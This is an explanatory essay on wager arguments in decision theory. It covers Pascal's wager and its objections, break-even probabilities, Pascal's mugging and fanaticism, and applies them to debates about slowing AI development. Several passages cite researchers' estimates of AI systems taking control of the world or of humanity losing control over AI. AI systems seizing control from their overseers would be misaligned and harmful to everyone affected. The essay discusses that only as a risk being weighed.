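# Wager Arguments and Catastrophic Risk in Decisions about Transformative Technology

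## What a wager argument is

A wager argument is an argument for doing something that rests on how much one could gain or lose, without showing that the gain or loss is likely. The best-known example is from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that a person unsure whether God exists should live as a believer because the possible reward is infinite. Later writers have reasoned in a similar way about nuclear war, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Wager arguments can also be made for speeding up a technology, for example because it might cure most diseases.

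Arguments of this kind are practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* separates having reason to think a claim true from having reason to bring oneself to believe it, and Pascal offers only a reason for believing. A householder who buys fire insurance makes the everyday version of the move. She does not expect a fire, and a neighbour who shows her that fires are rare has not yet shown that she wasted her money. (He would also need to talk about the price of the policy and the price of the house.)

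In 2026 the heads of AI companies, economists and governments argue openly about how much risk to take. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September that the AI industry should slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, largely agreed, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). President Donald Trump has stressed winning the race against China and has chosen voluntary checks on new models over an industry-wide mandate, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The economist Justin Wolfers, in Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, treats the matter as a question of price. People turn to wager arguments in situations like this one, where nobody can say with authority how reasonable the fears are.

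### The decision table

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. Its basic tool is a table, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The rows are the acts available to her, taking the umbrella or leaving it. The columns are states, the things outside her control that affect the result, in this case rain or no rain. Each cell holds an outcome, such as coming home wet. To compare the acts, she also needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is.

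Now put a powerful new technology in place of the umbrella.

| | The technology would prove safe (probability 1 − p) | The technology would prove catastrophic (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | gain of G | loss of L |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Refraining scores zero in both columns because nothing changes. The columns describe what the technology is like, which the decision does not alter. A column headed "a catastrophe happens" would confuse the act with the state, because launching is one possible cause of a catastrophe.

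The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The orthodox rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 60 percent. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she gets that outcome whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

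The best choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order. If the walker's utilities change to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, her ranking stays the same. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Wager arguments depend on these distances more than any other kind of argument does.

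### Break-even and swamping

Launching has an expected utility of (1 − p) × G − p × L. Refraining has an expected utility of 0. The two are equal when

(1 − p) × G = p × L, which rearranges to p = G / (G + L).

That value of p is the break-even probability. Launching has the higher expected utility if the chance of catastrophe is lower than this, and refraining does if it is higher. For example, someone who stands to win or lose one dollar on a coin toss has a break-even probability of 1/(1 + 1), or one half, which is correct because playing and not playing are equally good for her if the coin is fair.

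For a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. Raising the loss pushes it down fast:

| Gain | Loss | Break-even probability (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

In the last row, two people can disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe and still have to make the same choice. If one thinks it is one in ten and the other thinks it is one in a million, both should refrain from launching, because even for the second person launching is worth about 10 − 1,000 = −990. This is swamping, where one outcome's term in the expected-utility sum outweighs all the others combined. The probability then hardly affects the decision, although someone who put the chance at one in a billion should still launch.

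In Pascal's wager, an infinite reward swamps all other considerations, but Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a large enough finite value has the same effect. An argument has a finite audience, so someone in it assigns the lowest probability above zero. If she says one in a million, then in the running example any loss above roughly ten million makes the argument work for her and for everyone less sceptical.

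The same arithmetic can also favor launching. With a gain of a billion and a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability of disaster is 99.9999 percent, so launching has the higher expected value even when disaster is nearly certain. With a gain and a loss of a billion each, the break-even probability is one half. The result depends on the ratio of loss to gain, so an argument that puts a huge number on one side also needs an estimate of the other. In Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers advises counting the zeros. He thinks the prize and the disaster at stake in AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so the trillions that investors might lose in a slowdown hardly matter. This is a good swamping argument for ignoring the investors' losses, but it cannot decide between the prize and the disaster. Both are enormous, so that choice still depends on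 the probability of disaster.

A number like "a billion" can be derived from the gambles a person would accept. This is the standard account of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Her utility for Bangkok is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, in the launch table, a person who would accept at most a 1 percent chance of catastrophe for the gain counts the loss as 99 times the gain. The size of the loss and the break-even probability thus describe the same preference. Anyone who enters a billion for the loss, against a gain of 10, is committed to giving up that gain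 to avoid a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of catastrophe. Some people will accept this, but others will find that they chose the number only because it sounded serious enough.

### The five parts

Written out, the wager for caution runs like this:

1. The choice before this agent, now, is to launch or to refrain.
2. A catastrophe would cost L, and a safe launch would bring G, which is far smaller.
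3. The probability that launching would prove catastrophic is above G / (G + L).
4. One should choose the act with the highest expected utility.
5. So this agent should refrain.

Advocates often use a weaker claim in the third line, that the probability is "not zero". That is enough only if the loss is infinite, or so large that it can be treated as infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives an example from the 1970s, when an opponent of research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) wanted a total ban if a killer bacterium had "even the smallest possibility of occurring".

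A wager argument has five parts: the stakes, the probability, the rule that combines them, the list of options, and who bets and when. Any one of these can be flawed even if the other four are sound.

Most disputes about the stakes of AI concern the loss, but the gain is disputed too. Amodei has predicted that US economic growth will rise from about 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026), an Oxford economist calls such hopes an illusion. He thinks AI could do most in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of output, so doubling their productivity would add about 20 percent once. If he is right and the gain in the running example is 1 instead of 10, the break-even probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A sceptic about AI's benefits therefore has less reason to gamble, even if he doesn't particularly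 fear the technology.

The rule of maximizing expected utility can also fail. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which it seems to many people to give the wrong answer. Someone might accept every number in the table and still prefer to consider only the worst possible outcome, or to ignore very small chances.

It is easy to overlook options missing from a wager argument, because a table with two rows looks complete. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from launching today is 5 percent. Launching is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so refraining is better. A third option is to launch after a year of tests, with a slightly smaller gain of 9 and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. That is worth about 8, which is better than either. Launching today is still worse than never launching, but it does not follow that one should never launch. Altman reasoned similarly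 when he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be."

A wager argument also depends on who is betting and when. Pascal told his reader that betting "is not optional", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the bet as a decision, at a given time, to embark on a whole way of life. A company deciding whether to release a model this month has a different decision table from a government deciding whether to permit such models at all. A single G and a single L also don't show who would gain and who would lose. The people who would bear the loss may not have placed a bet themselves, which is the complaint in the headline of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.

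### Which probability

Decisions under risk involve known probabilities, while decisions under uncertainty involve probabilities that are unknown or disputed. A fair coin toss involves risk, and so, roughly, does a house fire, since insurers have long records. AI catastrophe involves uncertainty. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Inc. Russia. In November he spoke of about 20 percent within a year, as Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* reported. The later figure also covers any collateral damage from misaligned AI that stops people living normally, so the two figures do not show how far his view moved. He calls his estimates subjective, and there is no generally accepted model for checking them. Aaron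 Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI, told TVW that the median estimate among surveyed AI researchers is something like 10 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown.

Sometimes one act does at least as well as another in every state and better in some. This is called dominance, and it settles the choice without exact probabilities, as long as each state's probability is above zero. Neither act dominates in the launch table, because launching is better if the technology is safe and worse if it is not. Even so, a dispute about p affects the choice only when the break-even probability falls inside the disputed range. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rival values of p are 4, 10 and 20 percent. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, break-even is about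 1 percent, so all three values lead to refraining. With a gain of 100, it is about 9 percent, so someone who accepts 4 percent should launch and the other two should not. Finding out who is right then becomes quite valuable.

Treating those figures as values of p is crude because of the other distinction, between the total probability of a catastrophe and the change in it that one act brings about (its marginal probability). Expected utility needs the probability of each outcome given the act, and most published estimates are totals. The launch table hid the difference by assuming that refraining removes all danger. Suppose instead that a laboratory has rivals. If it launches, the chance of catastrophe from any source is 20 percent; if it refrains, the rivals carry on and the chance is 19.5 percent. Keep the gain at 10, which the laboratory gets only if it launches and no catastrophe follows,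 and the loss at 1,000:

- Launch: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192
- Refrain: 0 − 0.195 × 1,000 = −195

Launching is the better choice even though the total probability is twenty times the break-even figure of 1 percent. If refraining would lower the probability to 10 percent, perhaps because rivals would also refrain, then refraining would be worth −100 and would be much the better choice. At these stakes, launching is a bad bet if it adds more than 0.8 percentage points to the total probability.

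A frightening total probability of catastrophe does not by itself show that a given act is wrong, and a small change in that probability can matter a great deal when the loss is large. In his November remarks, Christiano put the chance of AI systems taking control at about 50 percent if development continues in the fastest and easiest way. To argue from that figure for slowing down, one also needs the chance of their taking control if development is slower. His 20 percent figure cannot be used for this because it covers a single year and a broader set of harms.

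Wolfers frames his question in marginal terms from the start, using airbags as a comparison. An airbag adds several hundred dollars to the price of a car and reduces the driver's risk of dying on the road, but doesn't eliminate it. The buyer weighs the added price against the reduction in risk.

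## Pascal's argument: how it works and where it fails

Someone buying an airbag needs some idea of how much it will lower her risk. Pascal wanted an argument that would work without any such estimate. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so he offered a bet instead of a proof like those of Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes.

Pascal left the wager argument in notes for a book he never finished, the *Pensées*. The passage fills both sides of two pieces of paper, with erasures and afterthoughts. Ian Hacking's *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972) distinguishes three arguments in the passage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely follows his division. All three have the same two options, wagering for God and wagering against. In the Trotter translation (Pascal, 1910), an objector says the true course is not to wager at all, and Pascal answers, "You are embarked." Someone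 who puts the question off lives without religion in the meantime, so she has wagered against. Pascal advises anyone who cannot believe at will to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

### Nothing to lose

The first argument uses no probabilities.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | she wins everything | nothing changes |
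| Wager against God | she is miserable | nothing changes |

The worst result of wagering for God is that nothing changes, which is also the best result of wagering against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this superdominance. It is stronger than dominance, which only compares the acts within each state of the world.

The argument assumes that a believer loses nothing if there is no God, and that there is some chance that God exists. The first premise is false for many people, and Pascal has his objector say so at once: "I may perhaps wager too much." Suppose that, if there is no God, a devout life is worth 8 to someone and an easygoing life is worth 10. Wagering against God then has the better outcome in that case, so neither act dominates.

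At the end of the passage, Pascal argues that the believer gains in this life too, even if God does not exist. She will become humble, generous and a sincere friend, he writes, and will miss only "poisonous pleasures". If he is right, she should live as a believer even if God's existence is impossible, and the choice is no longer a gamble. But his argument depends on religious people living better, which is probably true of some readers and false of others.

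### Even odds

In his second argument, Pascal accepts that the believer stakes her one earthly life, and he assumes that God is as likely to exist as not. He first imagines a modest prize of three lives.

| | God exists (probability 1/2) | God does not exist (probability 1/2) | Expected number of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wager against God | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the prize were two lives, wagering and not wagering would each have an expected value of one life, so Pascal says that one "might still wager". If it were three lives, one would have to wager. The prize in Pascal's argument is an eternity of happiness, which makes the case for wagering even stronger.

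The premise that God's existence has a probability of one half, which Hacking found "monstrous", fails. Pascal seems to derive it from our ignorance, as if two possibilities we know nothing about must be equally likely. But by the same reasoning, if we add some other God to the list, each possibility gets one third. Thomas Morris defends the figure of one half for a reader whose evidence for and against God balances. The argument may work for her, but a reader who puts God's existence at one in a thousand would be staking one life to win three, with an expected return of 0.003 lives.

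### Any chance at all

Pascal noticed that once the prize is infinite, the argument doesn't depend on the probability being one half. This gives the third argument, the one people usually mean by "Pascal's wager". We can keep 8 and 10 as the values of the two earthly lives, and suppose that someone who wagers against a God who exists ends up at −100.

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
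|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 8 |
| Wager against God | −100 | 10 |

(Some commentators would put minus infinity where the −100 stands. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, which suggests a finite number.)

The premises are that this table is right, that the reader gives God's existence a probability above zero, and that she should maximize expected utility. The arithmetic needs two rules: infinity times any positive number is infinity, and infinity plus any ordinary number is infinity. A reader who puts God's existence at one in a thousand gets:

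- Wager for God: 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × 8 = ∞
- Wager against God: 0.001 × (−100) + 0.999 × 10 = 9.89

At one in a trillion the first line is still ∞ and the second is about 10. This is swamping at its most extreme. The break-even probability is zero, so a sceptic cannot escape by becoming more sceptical. (Pascal himself lapsed into talk of even odds again shortly afterwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.)

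A strict atheist can escape the argument because she gives God's existence zero probability. Zero times infinity is zero, so she compares 8 with 10 and wagers against God. Many philosophers think it dogmatic to give zero probability to anything possible, but Hájek and Jackson discuss other ways out. Pascal says that reason can decide nothing here, and a reader who agrees might not assign God's existence any probability, not even zero, so she has no expected utility to calculate. Or her probability might be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Pascal seems to have foreseen the infinitesimal case, because he requires "a finite number of chances of loss".

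An infinite utility is also hard to fit into the standard account of what utilities are. That account defines someone's utility for a trip to Bangkok by finding the lottery between trips to Cardiff and Amsterdam that she would exchange for it. Hájek and Jackson point out that when the options are salvation, a dollar and nothing, no lottery between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar. Any chance of salvation, however small, is better than the dollar, and a zero chance is worse. This procedure therefore cannot assign salvation an infinite utility.

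### The coin toss

Suppose a reader grants Pascal all three premises. It still does not follow that she should wager for God, as Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, showed by developing points that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff had made. She could toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads, and wager against if it lands tails. For the reader at one in a thousand, this plan is worth

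0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 9.89 = ∞

which is exactly what wagering outright is worth. She could also wager for God only if her lottery ticket wins, at odds of one in a million:

0.000001 × ∞ + 0.999999 × 9.89 = ∞

Pascal's rule was to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and now a great many acts tie for first place.

Hájek then argues that the coin is unnecessary. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer may still become a believer one day, and she should give that some probability. Going for a beer therefore has infinite expected utility too, and so does worshipping the devil, since devil worshippers sometimes convert. Every act ties with every other, so expected utility can no longer guide any decision.

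Pascal's argument applies even to sceptics because an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, however unlikely they think God is. But this also means that any act with some chance of leading them to God has infinite expected value, so the argument gives them no reason to prefer the acts that are more likely to do so.

Bradley Monton replied that if the coin lands tails, she has the same reason to toss it again, and if she keeps tossing, it will land heads sooner or later. But this reply depends on the device she uses. Robertson described a series of dice with four sides, then nine, then sixteen and so on, for which the chance of ever wagering for God is only one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton recovered Monton's result by imagining uncountably many rolls, which they conceded nobody could carry out.

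George Schlesinger has a simpler answer, which is to break the tie by choosing whatever makes salvation most probable. This is surely what a person who accepted Pascal's table would do. Jeffrey had remarked that anyone would prefer a 99 percent chance of heaven to a 1 percent chance, although both have infinite expected utility. But Schlesinger's principle is an additional rule that is neither part of Pascal's argument nor implied by maximizing expected utility.

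Rejecting Pascal's premises may not be enough to escape the problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a billion that his table is right. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so all acts tie in her own calculations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "Pascal's Revenge". This problem is a reason to keep infinite utilities out of decision theory, or at least to handle them with different mathematics.

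### The imam's wager

The table itself has too few columns. Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, remarked that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal had in mind the Catholic God, so "God does not exist" covers every case in which that God doesn't exist, including those in which some other God does.

| | Pascal's God exists | A rival God exists | Neither exists |
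|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Pascal's God | ∞ | −∞ | 8 |
| Worship the rival | −∞ | ∞ | 8 |

If Pascal's God has a probability of 30 percent and the rival has a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected value of the first row is 0.3 × ∞ − 0.001 × ∞ + 0.699 × 8. This reduces to ∞ − ∞, which is undefined because ∞ + 1 = ∞, so the difference could equally be 0 or 1. The second row is undefined for the same reason, so the table can't be used to rank them, even though Pascal's God is 300 times as likely as the rival. If both Gods punish only finitely, both rows come to ∞, and the reader can conclude that she should worship one of the Gods but not which one.

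Later writers added to the list. J. L. Mackie suggested that salvation might belong to the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunnis or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed that one can easily invent more by imagining, for each real number x, a God who likes contemplating x above all else. Some of the rivals punish what Pascal recommends. William James thought God might not reward people who come to believe for such mercenary reasons, and one can also imagine a God who saves only honest atheists.

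The usual defence is to choose the likeliest God, using probability to separate options that are all infinitely good. This requires some reason to think one God likelier than another. Jeff Jordan would dismiss Gods with "no backing of tradition", which rules out Cargile's inventions but not the imam's God. James Franklin says the worldly Parisians Pascal was addressing around 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka answers that they knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have thought of more. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue for a perfect being as the simplest hypothesis, much as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data.

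The argument from simplicity is the best of these because it would apply to a reader anywhere and at any time. But all of them are arguments about which God is more probable, and Pascal had promised the reader that she could decide without settling such questions.

### Repairs and what they cost

Hájek looked for ways to rescue the wager from his own objection. One uses the surreal numbers, a system that the mathematician John Conway constructed. It contains an infinite number, ω (omega), which is larger than every whole number but obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Half of ω is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. With ω in place of ∞, the reader at one in a thousand gets:

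- Wager for God outright: 0.001ω + 7.992
- Toss the coin: 0.0005ω + 8.941

The coin toss has the better finite part, but the gap of 0.0005ω is itself infinite, so wagering outright wins.

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) apply these numbers to a choice among rival gods. In their example, Zeus saves his own followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. Followers of Athena or Apollo never do better than Zeus's followers or atheists, so the decision table needs only two rows, one for following Zeus and one for atheism.

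| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

Someone who gives these four states probabilities of 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent gets 0.7ω + 10 for following Zeus and −0.1ω + 10 for atheism, so she should follow Zeus. With probabilities of 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent, she gets 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus and 0.3ω + 50 for atheism, so she should be an atheist. Athena treats everyone alike, so the choice depends on whether Zeus is more likely than Apollo. Using ω gives a definite answer where ∞ gave none, but finding it requires weighing the evidence about the gods. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but does not do what its defenders claim.

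Surreal infinities also come in different sizes, with no largest one. If Apollo's reward for atheism is a large enough infinity, atheism has the higher expected utility even for someone who thinks Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo. She can avoid this conclusion by giving Apollo an infinitesimal probability, but then someone else can describe an Apollo who offers an even larger reward.

Hájek objects to the surreal repair on different grounds. Pascal promised that whoever wins the bet gains everything, but with surreal utilities salvation is far from everything. ω + 1 is better than ω, and ω × ω is infinitely better than ω, just as ω is infinitely better than a dollar. Hájek presents this as a dilemma for any version of the wager. If nothing can improve on the prize, a coin toss for it seems to be worth as much as the prize itself, but if the coin toss is worth less, the prize is no longer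 the best thing possible. Chen and Rubio doubt that it is rational to rank salvation alone as highly as salvation plus an apple, and anyone who isn't defending Pascal's theology can probably agree. It is a more serious problem that the wager depends on probabilities again, because the point of the argument was to avoid them.

Two of Hájek's other repairs avoid infinite numbers. One keeps separate scores for heavenly and earthly value and uses the earthly score only to break ties. The other measures average pleasure per unit of time. By this measure, drinking cognac forever beats drinking mediocre coffee forever, although both add up to infinity, and a finite earthly life adds nothing to an average over eternity. On either method, a coin toss for salvation counts half as much as wagering outright. The objection that salvation should be the best possible prize applies to both, since a third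 score could outrank the heavenly one, and a more pleasant heaven would have a higher average.

Paul Bartha's repair, which Hájek and Jackson describe, replaces single utilities with comparisons. It measures how far option A lies above a baseline Z, relative to option B:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

A result of 2 means that A is twice as far above the baseline as B. On such a scale, salvation can be infinitely better than a pleasant life, while a half chance of salvation is only half as good as salvation. To deal with rival gods, Bartha also lets the reader revise her probabilities in rounds, raising each God's probability in proportion to how good a bet that God looked in the round before. He accepts only sets of probabilities that this process leaves unchanged, and some of them favour wagering as Pascal wanted. The method seems to have a serious drawback, because a God who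 promises more looks like a better bet, so making a promise more generous can make it more credible.

The simplest repair is to make the reward very large but finite. With the values 8, 10 and −100 from before, a reader who gives God a probability of one in a thousand should wager for God if salvation is worth more than 1,898. For a reader at one in a million, it must be worth about two million. The coin toss is no longer a problem, because a half chance of a finite prize is worth half as much. But if salvation is worth two million, a reader at one in a billion can decline. The advocate then has to raise the value solely so that the argument applies to her, or else give her reasons to think God more likely. Michael Rota takes the second approach and recommends a wager on Christianity to people who already give it a probability of at least one half.

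Chen and Rubio object that finite utilities misdescribe some believers' preferences. They imagine Theresa, who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Odin is the true god and a 40 percent chance that Ra is. No amount of money would persuade her to worship Ra. If salvation had a finite value for her, and she valued every extra dollar equally, some sum would persuade her. People like Theresa may well exist, but someone making an argument to the general public can hardly assume that readers share her preferences.

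### What a later wager needs

The argument for banning recombinant DNA research has the same weakness as Pascal's wager if a killer bacterium counts as an infinite loss. The research then has an expected utility of minus infinity. So does the ban, because somebody might break it, and so does every other policy that leaves any chance of the bacterium. An infinite loss is therefore no reason to prefer the ban. An advocate of the ban needs to treat the loss as finite, however large, so that making it less likely counts as an improvement.

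She also needs a probability that changes with the evidence. If experiments showed that the altered bacteria die within minutes outside the laboratory, her case should become much weaker. If it would not, she is relying on the bare possibility of disaster, as Pascal relied on any chance that God exists. A finite payoff does not guarantee that evidence can weaken the case. In Pascal's mugging, a finite version of the wager, a stranger can offset any doubt by promising a larger reward.

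She also has to answer the imam's objection, because the research she wants to stop might have produced a vaccine against a natural plague. That gives her a wager for continuing the research as well, just as people can wager on AI in both directions. If both losses are finite, she can compare them, but she has to find out how likely the bacterium and the plague each are, and how much a ban would change either.

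## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Suppose a ban on recombinant DNA research would certainly cause 1,000 deaths by delaying a vaccine, but would also eliminate a probability p of a catastrophe that would kill N people. If every life counts equally, the ban has the higher expected utility when p × N is more than 1,000. If p is one in a million, the catastrophe would have to kill more than a billion people. If p is one in 10^15, it would have to kill more than 10^18, which is over a hundred million times the number of people now alive.

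Numbers of that size do appear in arguments, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies could hold 10^23 people. According to Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Bostrom inferred that even on a conservative estimate, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Someone who acted on this would let 100,000 people die and would almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe by doing so.

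A sacrifice can be right even if it will almost certainly prove unnecessary, as with buying fire insurance. Russell gives the example of Kayla, who skips her mother's birthday party because she has a slight cough and might give her grandfather COVID-19. It is harder to say whether some probabilities are so low that no finite loss, however large, could justify a real sacrifice to avoid it.

### The mugger

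The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem in 2007 with a story quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that a threat may not become less believable fast enough to offset the growing number of victims. A standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to base the probability of a hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, with each extra binary digit halving the probability. If adding another arrow to the number of victims takes ten more digits, the probability falls about a thousandfold, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write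 out. A person who reasons this way should find the bigger threat more persuasive.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and made the victim Blaise Pascal, who counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the bargaining. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal can find no mistake in the mathematics.

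Pascal might reply, as Diderot's imam would, that some other being may reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, so the two prospects cancel. They cancel only if they are equally likely. If Pascal thinks the man in front of him is more likely than the other being to deliver the reward, by even one part in 10^20, a promise of more than 10^20 days restores the problem. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*. A friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own estimates of expected utility, and Russell examines how far this would protect him.

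The argument does not need magic either. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, relying on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act affects it.

### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem in Pascal's mugging remains even if Pascal does not rely on expected utility. In the paper's story, someone on her deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and with each further offer he multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

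| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about one half |
| 2,301 | 10^2,301 | about 10 percent |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | about 1 percent |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | about one in a million |
| 34,522 | 10^34,522 | about one in 10^15 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies her possible reward by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 trades, she has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

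She can respond in only three ways. She can accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large good (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). She can say that at least one trade was not an improvement, which they call timidity. Or she can reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

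Timidity is harder to accept than it may look at first. The factors of ten and 0.999 are only examples. The devil could lower the probability by a millionth of a percent at each step and raise the payoff by as much as she likes, and a timid person should still refuse at least one of the trades.

Denying transitivity is an unattractive way out, and Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue it. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but the first ticket to the last, will pay a small fee for every trade and another to return to the first ticket, so she ends up with her original ticket and less money.

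The same reasoning works for losses. A 99.9 percent chance of 10,000 deaths seems clearly worse than 1,000 certain deaths. A 99.8 percent chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse again, and after about 34,500 such steps, a one in 10^15 chance of some enormous number of deaths is worse than 1,000 certain deaths. A government that accepts every comparison should therefore impose the research ban at one in 10^15 if the possible catastrophe is large enough. If it would refuse the ban however large the catastrophe, it has to reject one of the comparisons. Beckstead and Thomas think rejecting one is even less plausible for losses than for gains, because a further year of suffering does not seem less bad when many others have come before it.

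### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the fanatical answer in *In defence of fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

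Wilkinson begins by questioning the intuition against this. In experiments, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and many rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than a safe one. If our intuitions fail at 1 percent, he argues, we should not trust them at far lower probabilities. This argument weakens the intuition but doesn't remove it, since many people who can do the arithmetic and who insure their houses still refuse to pay the mugger.

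He also concedes that refusing one of the devil's trades might seem a minor drawback. His more ambitious argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a half chance of saving two people stochastically dominates a half chance of saving one. Hardly anyone denies that we should prefer the dominant option. The principle alone does not settle the choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving billions, because the sure option is more likely to save at least one life, and the gamble is more likely to save at least two.

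Now suppose the donor cares about the total value in the world, including everything that happened in the past, and is very unsure how much that is. Her probabilities for the possible totals form a wide, low curve. Saving one life for certain shifts the whole curve very slightly to the right. The gamble moves a thin slice of the curve very far to the right. If the curve is wide enough, moving the slice raises the chance of reaching each total by more than the slight shift does, so the gamble stochastically dominates saving the one life.

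According to Wilkinson, a Cauchy distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, is wide enough if its scale is at least the sure gain divided by the gamble's probability. For a sure gain of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-million chance, that is a scale of at least a billion lives. A donor meets this condition if she thinks it at least as likely as not that her central guess about the world's value is wrong by more than the equivalent of a billion lives.

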